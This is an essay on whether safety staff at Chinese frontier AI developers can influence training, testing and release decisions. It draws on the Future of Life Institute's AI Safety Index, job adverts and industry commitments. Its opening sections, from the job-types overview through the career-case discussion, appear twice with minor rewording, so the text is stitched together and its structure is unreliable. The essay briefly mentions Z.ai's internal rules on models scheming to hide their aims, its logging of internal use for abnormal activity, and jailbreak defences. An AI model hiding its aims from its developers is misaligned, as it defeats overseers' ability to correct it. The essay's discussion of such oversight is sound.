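# Can safety staff at Chinese frontier AI developers shape what their companies do?

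## What is a safety job at a Chinese AI developer, and why might someone take it?

A frontier developer builds AI models that are at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. China has at least six: Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance. Most of them publish open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run and that the developer cannot recall. All six need people who keep the models from doing harm, and some people worried about the risks of advanced AI wonder whether to take such a job. Someone inside a developer can in principle affect what a model learns, which tests it has to pass and who gets to use it. It is harder to tell whether staff at Chinese companies can do so in practice, because outsiders have little evidence beyond job adverts, company statements and press reports.

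The six differ a good deal as employers. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, and that its job adverts list government institutions and state-owned enterprises among its target clients. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, has a research team for its Qwen models, which developers use around the world. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by a hedge fund, became famous in early 2025 with its R1 model. It had only about 300 staff in mid-2026, according to The Strategist's *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), but planned to at least double every department. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, also came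 out of Tsinghua and was still a private company when Remler (2026) surveyed the field in *Red Lines*. MiniMax sells mainly to consumers, with a companion app and a video generator, and earns 73% of its revenue abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, builds its models in a unit named Seed.

### Anquan, and four kinds of job

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In AI policy it covers extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains, and it is often unclear which of these a document refers to. A job with *anquan* in its title may therefore involve reducing the risk of biological weapons, protecting models from hackers or controlling content about Taiwan, and an applicant has to read the duties to find out which.

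Frontier safety research deals with severe risks from advanced AI, such as AI helping people with weapons or cyberattacks, or humans losing control of it. In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). In its own advert, ByteDance says recruits will train AI agents to check that they are authorized to act and to stop when they should, test models for dangerous capabilities, and provide evidence "to guide development and deployment decisions". ByteDance does not say in the advert who weighs that evidence, or whether a bad result can delay a release.

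Product safety is work on a model in use, such as blocking harmful requests and filtering outputs. A *Model Safety Analyst* at ByteDance, according to its advert, designs safety evaluations and analyses the results so that colleagues can improve the model. The job is open to graduates in journalism, law or international relations as well as engineers.

Legal and content compliance staff work to get a model approved for launch. Any company that wants to launch a public model in China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, the standards issued in March 2025 cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. Companies must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. Some of the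 31 risks would be on a safety list in any country, but a compliance officer who does this job well also makes the model better at political censorship. DeepSeek has advertised compliance work under the title "AGI Legal Counsel", according to *China-related AI safety and governance*, a review by 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good.

Policy advisers help a company set up internal rules on risk and represent it to ministries and standards bodies. Alibaba has an in-house research institute for this. At companies without one, the closest equivalent may be a job in government relations, legal affairs or the chief executive's office.

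Job titles can mislead here, even in English. In its summer 2026 hiring round, DeepSeek sought engineers for a "Cybersecurity Special Project" who could write exploit code and train agents to find weaknesses in real products. The Strategist found no further explanation of the project's purpose. The work might help to repair software, but it also increases the capability that a frontier safety team would want to test for.

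Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many of the openings are for frontier safety. Wu and colleagues compared the six companies' adverts across eight areas, from coding agents to wearable devices, and safety was not one of them. That may reflect the researchers' interests as much as the companies', and they took their snapshot in June, before ByteDance's hiring drive. DeepSeek's next hiring round provides a little more evidence. Tao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that all of the roughly 150 positions it opened in September were in engineering and none were in AI research.

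### What counts as shaping practice

Safety staff's influence is worth claiming only where an outsider could in principle observe it. Safety staff shape practice when their work changes what a company trains, how it tests, what it releases or what it discloses, or when it changes a standard that binds other companies. For example, their work might lead a developer to drop dangerous text from its training data, withhold a model's weights until another test is done, or publish a result that embarrasses the company.

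On this definition, a published paper or a new department is not yet influence, though either may lead to it. Some changes at a company also have nothing to do with its safety staff. A Chinese developer must test a model on politically sensitive questions before launch, whoever works there, so those tests are evidence of the regulator's power, not the safety team's. Judging the staff's influence requires knowing what the company would have done without them, which outsiders can rarely see.

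### The career case and its condition

80,000 Hours describes several ways a researcher at a Chinese developer might do good. Their research could directly make the company's models safer, through work on alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), robustness (getting it to hold up under attack) or interpretability (finding out what happens inside it). Researchers who publish or speak at conferences may also interest others in safety. In the long run, someone who reaches a senior position could help shape industry standards, for example by contributing to draft policy.

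Some of these routes affect company decisions more directly than others. Safety research changes a model only if the people who train the model adopt it. Papers and talks reach other researchers, who may have no more say over releases than the author. Standards could have the most influence because they would bind competitors too, but reaching a position to shape them takes years of promotion, and safety specialists may be at a disadvantage there. Fu, a Chinese researcher, told Sixth Tone that people need to know safety research "won't hold their careers back", and that Fu's own work did not guarantee a reward.

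80,000 Hours adds, almost in passing, that the researcher should be working under leadership that already cares about the risks, because otherwise it can be hard to shift attitudes from within. I think this condition is the crux, because it removes much of what an idealistic applicant might hope to do.

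## What is a safety job at a Chinese AI developer, and why might someone take it?

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models near the most capable level. China has at least six: Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and ByteDance. Most of them publish open weights, which are model files that anyone can download and run and that the developer cannot recall. All of them need people to keep the models from doing harm, and some people who worry about the risks of advanced AI wonder whether to take such a job. Someone inside a developer can in principle affect what a model learns, which tests it has to pass and who gets to use it. It is harder to say whether staff at Chinese companies can do so in practice, because outsiders have little evidence beyond job adverts, company statements and press reports.

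The six differ a good deal as employers. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, grew out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) reports that Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by running models on its customers' own infrastructure, and that its job adverts list government institutions and state-owned enterprises among the clients it wants. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, has a research team for its Qwen models, which developers use around the world. DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company backed by a hedge fund, became famous in early 2025 with its R1 model. It still had only about 300 staff in mid-2026, according to *Job ads show DeepSeek aims for an AI agent with cybersecurity capabilities* (The Strategist, 2026), though it planned to at least double every department. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models,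 also came out of Tsinghua and was still a private company when *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026) surveyed the field. MiniMax sells mainly to consumers, with a companion app and a video generator, and earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, according to Wu, Denain and Ho. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, builds its models in a unit named Seed.

### Anquan, and four kinds of job

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains that in AI policy it covers extreme risks, the cybersecurity of models and the control of politically sensitive content. It is often unclear which of these a document refers to. A job with *anquan* in its title may therefore involve biological weapons risks, protection against hackers or censorship of topics such as Taiwan, and applicants have to read the duties to find out which.

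Frontier safety research deals with severe risks from advanced AI, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks and loss of human control. In October 2026 ByteDance's Seed announced an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers for Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose, according to AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026). According to ByteDance's advert, recruits will train AI agents to check that they are authorized to take an action and to stop when they should, test models for dangerous capabilities, and provide evidence "to guide development and deployment decisions". ByteDance does not say in the advert who weighs that evidence, or whether a bad result can hold up a release.

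Product safety is work on a model in use, such as blocking harmful requests and filtering outputs. ByteDance has advertised for a *Model Safety Analyst* to design safety evaluations and analyse the results so that colleagues can improve the model. Graduates in journalism, law or international relations can apply, as well as engineers.

Legal and content compliance staff do the work needed to get a model approved for launch. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and meet its standards. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, the standards issued in March 2025 cover 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. They also require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that the company updates every month. Some of the 31 risks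 would appear on a safety list in any country, but a compliance officer who does this job well also makes the model better at political censorship. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which helps people find careers that do good, says DeepSeek has advertised compliance work under the title "AGI Legal Counsel".

Policy advisers help set a company's internal rules on risk and represent it to ministries and standards bodies. Alibaba has an in-house research institute for this. At companies without one, the closest equivalent may be a job in government relations, legal affairs or the chief executive's office.

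Even a detailed job advert can fail to explain what the job is for. In its summer 2026 hiring round, DeepSeek sought engineers for a "Cybersecurity Special Project" who could write exploit code and train agents to find weaknesses in real products. The Strategist found no further explanation of the project. The work might help to repair software, but it also increases a capability that a frontier safety team would want to test for.

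Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many of the openings are for frontier safety. Wu and colleagues compared the six companies' adverts across eight areas, from coding agents to wearable devices, but safety was not one of them. This may reflect the researchers' interests as much as the companies', and they collected the adverts in June, before ByteDance's hiring drive. DeepSeek's next hiring round provides a little more evidence. Tao (2026) reported in *DeepSeek to hire 150 engineers as AI race shifts to systems, applications* that DeepSeek opened about 150 positions in September, all in engineering and none in AI research.

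### What counts as shaping practice

Safety staff shape practice when their work changes what a company trains, how it tests, what it releases or what it discloses, or when it changes a standard that binds other companies. For example, a developer might remove a body of dangerous text from its training data, withhold a model's weights until it has run further tests, or publish a result that embarrasses the company. Such influence is worth claiming only where an outsider could in principle observe it.

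On this definition, publishing a paper or creating a new department is not in itself influence, though either may lead to it. Some changes in what a company does are not evidence of its safety staff's influence either. A Chinese developer must test a model on politically sensitive questions before launch, whoever works there, so those tests are evidence of the regulator's power rather than the safety team's. Influence is hard to judge because outsiders can rarely see what the company would have done without its safety staff.

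### The career case and its condition

80,000 Hours describes several ways a researcher at a Chinese developer might do good. Research on alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend), robustness (getting it to withstand attacks) or interpretability (finding out what happens inside it) could directly make the company's models safer. Researchers who publish or speak at conferences may also interest others in safety. In the long run, someone who reaches a senior position could help shape industry standards, for example by contributing to draft policy.

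Some of these routes affect decisions more directly than others. Safety research changes a model only if the people who train the model adopt it. Papers and talks reach other researchers, who may have no more say over releases than the author. Shaping standards could give a researcher the most influence, because standards would bind competitors too, but it takes years of promotions to get there, and safety specialists may have trouble getting promoted. Fu, a researcher, told Sixth Tone that people need to know safety research "won't hold their careers back", and that Fu's own work was not necessarily rewarded.

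80,000 Hours also briefly attaches a condition to this case, which is that the researcher should work under leadership that already cares about the risks, because attitudes are otherwise hard to shift from within. A researcher may get a good idea adopted sooner under a sympathetic leader, but should not count on converting an indifferent one. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a longer 80,000 Hours guide written with US companies in mind, gives similar advice. It says that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" for joining, though it can be a bonus. Applicants also can't easily check whether a company's leadership cares about the risks. 80,000 Hours suggests talking to people who work there, but concedes, of policy jobs, that outsiders find it hard to tell which teams have real backing.

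Safety work could also do harm. A researcher might reduce the risks, or might "simply accelerate the technology" and worsen the race between developers, because a model that does what people want is more useful, so more people adopt it and build on it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models easier to control and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours still guesses that much alignment research lowers risk on balance. The worry has some basis at ByteDance, where Seed's recruitment post, as AsiaOne reports it, presents safety and alignment as core capabilities that will decide whether models can be used at scale. A company with that view has a commercial reason to listen to its safety staff, though it will presumably listen most readily to advice that helps it release products.

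80,000 Hours expects the median person in this field to have little impact. Having a large impact depends on four conditions: the person is in the right place at the right time, they have the judgement to push in the right direction, AI matters as much as people fear or hope, and the coordination problems are solvable but would not resolve on their own. Even if each condition had an independent 80% chance of being met, all four would be met only about 41% of the time, so little impact is the more likely outcome even under these fairly hopeful assumptions. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path to some people because the impact in the remaining cases could be very large and expertise on China is useful elsewhere.

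That forecast is only about people who work on coordination between China and the West. Applying it to a safety researcher at DeepSeek is an inference, though timing and judgement surely matter there too. The argument from a large upside is weaker for company jobs, because the unlikely large outcomes include harmful ones. The review is also labelled "Based on a shallow investigation", and its claim that the field is short of people relies on a count from October 2021, when three of 60 staff at two organisations worked on China. The guide to frontier companies has stronger evidence, including three surveys of people with relevant expertise, but it is about companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

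### Language, passports and later careers

For posts in China, strong Chinese and familiarity with the culture are nearly essential. Companies rarely require Chinese citizenship, which matters most in work close to the Chinese government. Since October 2025 China has also offered the K visa, which 80,000 Hours describes as a way for foreign professionals in science and technology to work there for longer and with more flexibility. In the technical adverts that Wu and colleagues studied, Chinese developers required 1.6 years of experience on average, compared with 5.5 at US developers. Most of these constraints don't apply to ByteDance's American posts. Its advert with a US salary, $254,400 to $588,000 a year, doesn't list Chinese among the qualifications. Whether a researcher in California would have much say in what the company does is a separate question.

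Working at a Chinese AI developer may also limit someone's later career options. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations on it. Huawei and SenseTime face trade restrictions too. 80,000 Hours thinks that time at such a company could make it harder to get a US security clearance or join sensitive projects with US partners, but it cites no cases. Only US citizens can get a clearance, and even they can lose it over significant ties with China, so a job at an unlisted company could also count against someone.

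### University labs and think tanks

Chinese universities do similar research, for example at Peking University's Alignment and Interaction Research Lab. Academics do not decide what a company trains, but they can interest students in the subject, and they sometimes work with developers, as Peking University researchers have with Alibaba on alignment. Nearly all Chinese think tanks are affiliated with the government, which gives their staff a more direct route to policy than staff at many American or British think tanks have. However, citizenship matters most at think tanks, and the best posts tend to go to graduates of a few top universities.

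These outsiders have had some success. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces CnAISDA, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, to years of effort by policy entrepreneurs and, before that, to the concerns of a small group of scientists. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, independently evaluates frontier models and publishes the results, as its newsletter *AI Safety in China* shows. A think tank looks like the more direct route for someone who mainly wants to shape standards. Someone who wants to alter a training run has to work at a developer, where they also get better models and more computing power to work with.

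### State power, and the claim that the models will come anyway

Remler, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, writes about US national security, but his argument also bears on careers. Chinese law obliges companies and citizens to assist the intelligence services, and the policy of military-civil fusion aims to make commercial breakthroughs available to the army. He concludes from this, and from the Communist Party's intolerance of independent centres of power, that no Chinese company can refuse the party. He also cites procurement data showing that the army is increasingly adopting Chinese models, particularly Alibaba's and DeepSeek's. If he is right, a safety researcher at a Chinese developer helps to improve a tool of the state.

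There is stronger evidence of military use than of the state compelling companies to assist. A statute shows what the state may demand, but not how often it has made such demands of these six companies, and Remler acknowledges that practical obstacles slow military adoption. Even a developer's truthful denial of military ties answers only part of the objection, because the army can download open weights like anyone else. Military use is also not unique to China. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a report card on AI companies, flagged the whole industry's turn towards it. The part of Remler's argument that remains specific to China is his point about refusal.

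The objection is also stronger for some jobs than for others. When the China Media Project asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts. Shaping such answers is ordinary compliance work, so the objection to it doesn't depend on speculation about secret orders. By contrast, a researcher who stops a model from helping with a pathogen protects everyone, although an agent that stays within its orders is also more useful to an army.

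The usual reply is that the models will be built anyway. A crude version of this argument is that somebody else would take the job. 80,000 Hours finds that version weak, because a job offer is a reason to think the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, and high pay suggests that talent is scarce. The argument also removes the reason for taking the job, since a replacement who would do the same harm would also do the same good.

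A narrower version of the argument still holds. If the models will come anyway, someone can improve matters by doing safety work that the company would otherwise have left undone, but not by adding capability. This supports taking a job in frontier safety research under leaders who want it, but gives little reason to take one that is about safety only in name. The argument also assumes that the safeguards last. Remler points out that further training can strip even strong safeguards from open-weight models at minimal cost, so at a developer that publishes its weights, the decision most worth influencing may be whether to release them.

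## How many safety staff are there, and what is known about their work?

There is no reliable total for safety staff at the six companies. Z.ai has a Safety Center whose technical staff work on product safety. The company put their number at ten or more in a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), but the Institute could not verify this. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, and it did not cover Moonshot, MiniMax or ByteDance. In October, ByteDance was recruiting ten people for its Alignment & Preparedness team.

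### How the Index grades companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies twice a year. In July 2026 it graded nine: Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French company Mistral. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. Most of the evidence was public, including research papers, model documentation and press reports. The institute also surveyed the companies to fill gaps in the public evidence, and five replied: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai.

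Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F, each in the domains they knew. They included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The overall score is the average of the six domain grades, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0.

| Company | Overall grade (score) | Governance grade | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 | Safety papers, 2023 to May 2026 |
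|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B | 5.7 | 46 |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | F | 0.0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | 0.5 | 4 |
| xAI | F (0.65) | F | 1.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | 0.0 | 0 |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | 0.5 | 0 |

Anthropic scored highest, and no company got better than a C+. The Chinese companies scored badly, but Z.ai and Alibaba finished ahead of one American company and one European one. Z.ai and Alibaba were 0.01 apart, which is too small a difference to mean anything because the scores are averages of a few people's judgements.

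A low grade can mean that a company does little about safety or that it publishes little, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it often can't tell which. In risk assessment, for example, all three Chinese companies got an F, largely because their model documentation does not describe tests for dangerous capabilities. Yet Z.ai told the Institute that the model it released was the same version that went through its final safety tests. If that is true, Z.ai ran tests but did not publish the details. It did publish its GLM-5 model's score of 43.2% on CyberGym, a benchmark of how well a model finds security holes in real software. The Institute notes that this score is not related to risk assessment. A safety team could use the score to argue for stronger safeguards, but outsiders can't tell whether Z.ai's team did.

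The Institute also warns that comparisons between countries are difficult, because American companies tend to publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese companies take their lead from laws, draft laws and government standards. Some documents may therefore be missing because China regulates AI differently. The reviewers did not accept this as a full excuse, and wrote that leaving the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity".

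The count of safety papers includes only research that could plausibly help to prevent large-scale harm, such as work on interpretability or tests for dangerous capabilities. The Institute found four such papers from Alibaba and none from Z.ai or DeepSeek. A product safety team could be busy all year without producing a qualifying paper, so Z.ai could still have a working Safety Center. The count matters more to applicants who hope to interest others in safety by publishing, which is one of the routes that 80,000 Hours describes.

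### What Z.ai says about its Safety Center

The survey asked companies about teams that focus mainly on technical safety research, and asked them to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. Z.ai listed one team, the Safety Center, and described only product safety work. It said the team prevents jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules), builds classifiers that detect harmful content and runs an "online safety controller".

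The "10+" figure covers researchers and engineers whose main team is the Safety Center, and leaves out lawyers, content reviewers and anyone who works on alignment while training the GLM models. It is hard to compare with other companies because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed their safety teams without giving their sizes. OpenAI named the heads of two of its teams, but Z.ai did not say in its answer who runs the Safety Center or whom that person reports to.

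Whom safety staff report to matters more for judging their influence than how many there are. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group recommends whether a model's safeguards are good enough, and the company's leaders can overrule it. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release models, but the chief executive has the last word. Safety staff don't have a veto at either company, but outsiders know whom safety staff have to persuade. Z.ai has not published a safety framework or governance structure that would show this.

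Z.ai's other answers suggest that it does more than its description of the Safety Center implies. It says it has formal risk rules for models that its own staff use, though they are less strict than its rules for public release. The internal rules cover cyberattacks, AI research by the models themselves, and scheming, in which a model hides its aims from its developers. Z.ai also says that it logs all internal use, keeps the logs for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity and can edit suspicious outputs as they appear. These are frontier safety concerns, yet Z.ai named no team that works on them. The Safety Center may have a wider role than Z.ai described, or the people who train the models may do this work. The answers may also overstate what Z.ai does, since the survey was mostly multiple choice and it is easy to tick a box.

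Z.ai also reported having every element of an emergency response that the survey listed. It says it can roll a model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours and tighten safeguards quickly, and that it has tested both. It also reports a live drill in the past year, agreed contacts with government agencies, and a written plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster. Of the people mentioned in Z.ai's answers, the commander comes closest to having the authority to act on a safety concern, but Z.ai did not identify the commander in the survey. A rollback only affects the copy on Z.ai's own servers, not weights that other people have downloaded, so safety staff at an open-weight developer need to persuade the company to act on their concerns before release.

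They would have to do so without much outside help. Z.ai said it had not commissioned any independent organisation to test its most capable model for dangerous capabilities before release. The other four companies that replied had all commissioned such tests. Z.ai's model may still have undergone the content tests that Chinese regulation requires, or later tests by groups such as Concordia AI. But if the Safety Center found a serious problem and managers dismissed it, no outside tester would have the same results.

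In response to another survey question, Z.ai said it had an internal plan to keep artificial general intelligence controllable, safe and beneficial. It said it had not published the plan because the field was developing quickly and the solutions were still uncertain. Staff might be able to cite such a plan when arguing with their managers, but nobody outside the company can check whether the company follows it.

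Z.ai similarly endorsed only two of three principles for how models reason. It agreed that people should be able to read a model's reasoning, and that developers should be careful not to train a model to disguise it. Neither Z.ai nor OpenAI endorsed the third principle, that companies should disclose the training pressures they apply to reasoning.

### Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance

According to the Future of Life Institute, Alibaba has two layers of safety staff, a team that works on the Qwen models and the wider group's security team. The Institute's summary does not include their sizes or how they divide the work. If the names are a fair guide, the Qwen team is better placed to change how a model is trained, while the security team probably deals more with services already in use. Applicants to Alibaba may want to ask which team a job is on.

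The reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly better marks for safety frameworks because both companies have dedicated safety teams, even though neither has published a framework. That seems generous, since a team can exist without changing any decision. DeepSeek got an F in the same domain. Its entry under safety teams is "Not applicable", which could mean it has no team, it has one it doesn't talk about, or the people who build its models also handle safety.

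In August 2026 TechNode, citing the Chinese site IT Home, reported that ByteDance had formed a top-level department for AI data and safety under Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming. The department has the same rank as Seed and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

However, nearly all the work that TechNode describes is about data. The department grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. It finds and cleans data, generates synthetic data, sets data standards and checks quality. This could matter a great deal for safety, because whoever selects the training data can remove instructions for making a pathogen. But the same work makes models more capable, and TechNode does not mention any filtering for dangerous material. The department's Chinese name probably uses *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security",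 so it may simply refer to data security. It is also unclear how the department relates to the Alignment & Preparedness team that Seed announced two months later.

### How senior safety staff are likely to be

Chinese developers ask for less experience than American ones, although the averages of 1.6 and 5.5 years overstate the gap. The Chinese average counts some adverts that state no requirement, such as those for campus recruitment, as requiring zero years. When Wu and colleagues compared only the adverts that gave a number, the Chinese average rose to 3.4 years and the American one stayed at 5.5. Campus recruitment accounts for nearly 20% of the Chinese companies' open engineering roles. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the company "hires on ability, not experience", and ByteDance runs a recruitment programme for students and recent graduates.

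These figures cover technical jobs in general, not just safety jobs. If the companies recruit safety staff in the same way, many of them will be in their first or second job. They can still do good technical work, but they might find it harder to tell a senior colleague that a launch has to wait. However, at a company where most people are young, someone with five years' experience may already count as senior.

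### Is safety more than a compliance duty?

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), published by the American non-profit Asia Society, describes what they saw and heard around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin concludes that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance and not as a research priority in its own right. People close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Misuse of AI for weapons gets comparatively little attention, and loss of control is largely absent from the companies' priorities. Developers follow the government's rules and already find them burdensome.

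If Graylin is right, compliance staff have the law behind them when they ask for a change, whereas frontier safety researchers are asking for work that nobody requires. The researchers also need computing power, which is scarce. Several of Graylin's contacts argued that American chip controls make developers more likely to skimp on safety. People who want more chips have an obvious reason to say this, but the basic point is plausible, because testing a model thoroughly uses processors that could otherwise train or run one. An applicant might learn more by asking how much computing power the safety team gets than by asking how many people are on it.

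Graylin's evidence comes from conversations with unnamed people at one conference, and the report doesn't say how many of them worked for developers. Graylin's account fits Z.ai's description of its Safety Center, but it fits less well with Z.ai's stated rules on scheming or with ByteDance's decision three months later to recruit for alignment and preparedness. The conclusion probably describes most developers in mid-2026, but it may not hold for every team.

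Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more optimistic and believed Chinese thinking about safety had changed a great deal in a year. But most of Triolo's examples are institutes rather than companies. The most technically capable is the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported body that trains its own models and runs a large evaluation platform called OpenCompass. Researchers at Tsinghua University and at Yi Zeng's institute in Beijing study which risks to test for and work on international standards. The two accounts could both be true if thinking about safety is changing faster at the institutes than at the companies.

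However, the institutes can't easily do the companies' testing for them. Triolo found little public evidence that the Shanghai laboratory can demand access to unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, or that its findings automatically affect regulators' approval. Unless a company gives outsiders access, only its own staff can test a model for severe risks before release.

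### What happens when staff disagree

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report a danger or a broken promise, what protects them from retaliation and who will investigate. The Future of Life Institute rated each company's policy on 29 points, such as whether staff can report anonymously or go directly to a regulator. It gave no marks where it found no information. Z.ai and DeepSeek scored zero on every point. Z.ai skipped the survey's questions about whistleblowing by answering that nothing had changed since the previous year.

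A company may have a policy that it doesn't publish, as Meta does, so a zero does not prove that Z.ai's staff have no way to raise a complaint. But people considering a job there can't look up who would hear a complaint, whether they could make it anonymously or what would protect them from dismissal. They would have to ask at the interview, which is awkward. ByteDance's recruits in San Jose might be better protected, because California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. Recruits would need to check whether it covers them.

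A written rule may not be enough to protect employees who speak up either. Alibaba's code of ethics tells employees to report violations to a compliance officer and promises that they will not suffer for it. In August 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault. According to the Institute, the company had ignored her internal complaints, though a vice-president who resigned over the scandal denied ignoring her. Alibaba fired the manager. That November it also fired the woman, accusing her of "spreading false information", and it dismissed ten other employees who had publicised the case internally. The case is five years old and had nothing to do with AI, but it is relevant to safety staff who plan to rely on the code.

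The lack of known channels for raising concerns makes staff silence hard for outsiders to interpret. The Institute found no public record of whistleblowers, retaliation or leaks at Z.ai or DeepSeek. Some reviewers thought this left little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reported incidents. The first view is stronger, because a company whose staff are afraid to speak would have the same clean record as one with nothing to hide. At OpenAI, resignations over safety and public disputes about non-disparagement clauses have shown outsiders some of the disagreements between staff and management. Without similar accounts from Chinese developers, the public record will mostly contain cases that companies chose to announce, and will leave out staff who raised concerns and were overruled.

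## Do pledges, regulations and standards give safety staff influence?

Staff who have no safe way to complain can still remind their managers of what the company has promised or what the law requires. Suppose a researcher wants three more weeks to test whether a new model could help someone make a pathogen. If neither a public promise nor a regulator requires the test, the researcher has to rely on the manager's goodwill. If the company has publicly promised such tests, the researcher can cite the promise when asking for the time, staff and processors to do them well, and a manager who refuses may embarrass the company. If a regulator requires the results before launch, a manager who refuses could prevent the company from launching the model.

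An obligation helps safety staff less if it is too vague to settle an argument, or if nobody outside the company would notice a breach. It also has to cover the risk they are concerned about, since a rule about political content may not help a researcher worried about pathogens.

### The Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments at an AI summit in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. The company would set out in its framework what level of severe risk it would not accept and what it would do if a model came close. In the extreme case, it would not develop or release the model. Signatories also promised to make particular people responsible for this work and give them enough resources. These voluntary pledges could be especially useful to safety staff, because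 an employee can ask which limit applies to a new model, who is testing for it and whether they have finished.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit, and doubts that their absence showed a lack of interest. MiniMax and 01.AI, another Chinese start-up, joined later. The list of signatories in the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) last grew in February 2025.

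More than a year after its deadline, Z.ai still had no published framework, the Future of Life Institute found, and neither did Alibaba or DeepSeek. The internal risk rules that Z.ai reported to the Institute may contain much of what a framework would.

No framework from Z.ai, MiniMax or any other Chinese developer seems to have appeared since, though one posted quietly in Chinese could have gone unnoticed. On 1 December, Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, listed recent safety work by Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba. The list includes tests, guardrails and restricted releases, but no safety framework. Tencent perhaps came closest. Tencent (2026) promised to publish system cards for its Hy4 model, and Thorbecke reports that the published card ran to 81 pages and included outside evaluations of frontier risks. A system card reports one model's test results,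 whereas a safety framework states in advance which results would stop a release. Tencent's staff can still cite the card as a precedent when the next model is due.

Companies can weaken their safety frameworks after publishing them. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model approached a red line. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Institute's reviewers thought this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Staff at those companies can no longer hold their managers to the original pledges. However, outsiders could see and criticise the change because those pledges were public. If Z.ai relaxed its internal rules, probably only its own staff would know.

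### The AIIA Commitments

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the AIIA Commitments. China's AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort. The China Media Project names seven of the signatories: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Zhipu, Huawei, the internet security company Qihoo 360 and a subsidiary of ByteDance.

According to Singer, the companies promised to look for severe threats by red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They also promised to set up organisational structures for frontier model safety, be open about what their models can and cannot do, protect data and critical infrastructure, and take suitable precautions with open-source projects. An employee who wants the company to create a safety team could quote the promise about structures. But Singer mentions no minimum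 size or budget, so a company could presumably keep that promise with a very small team.

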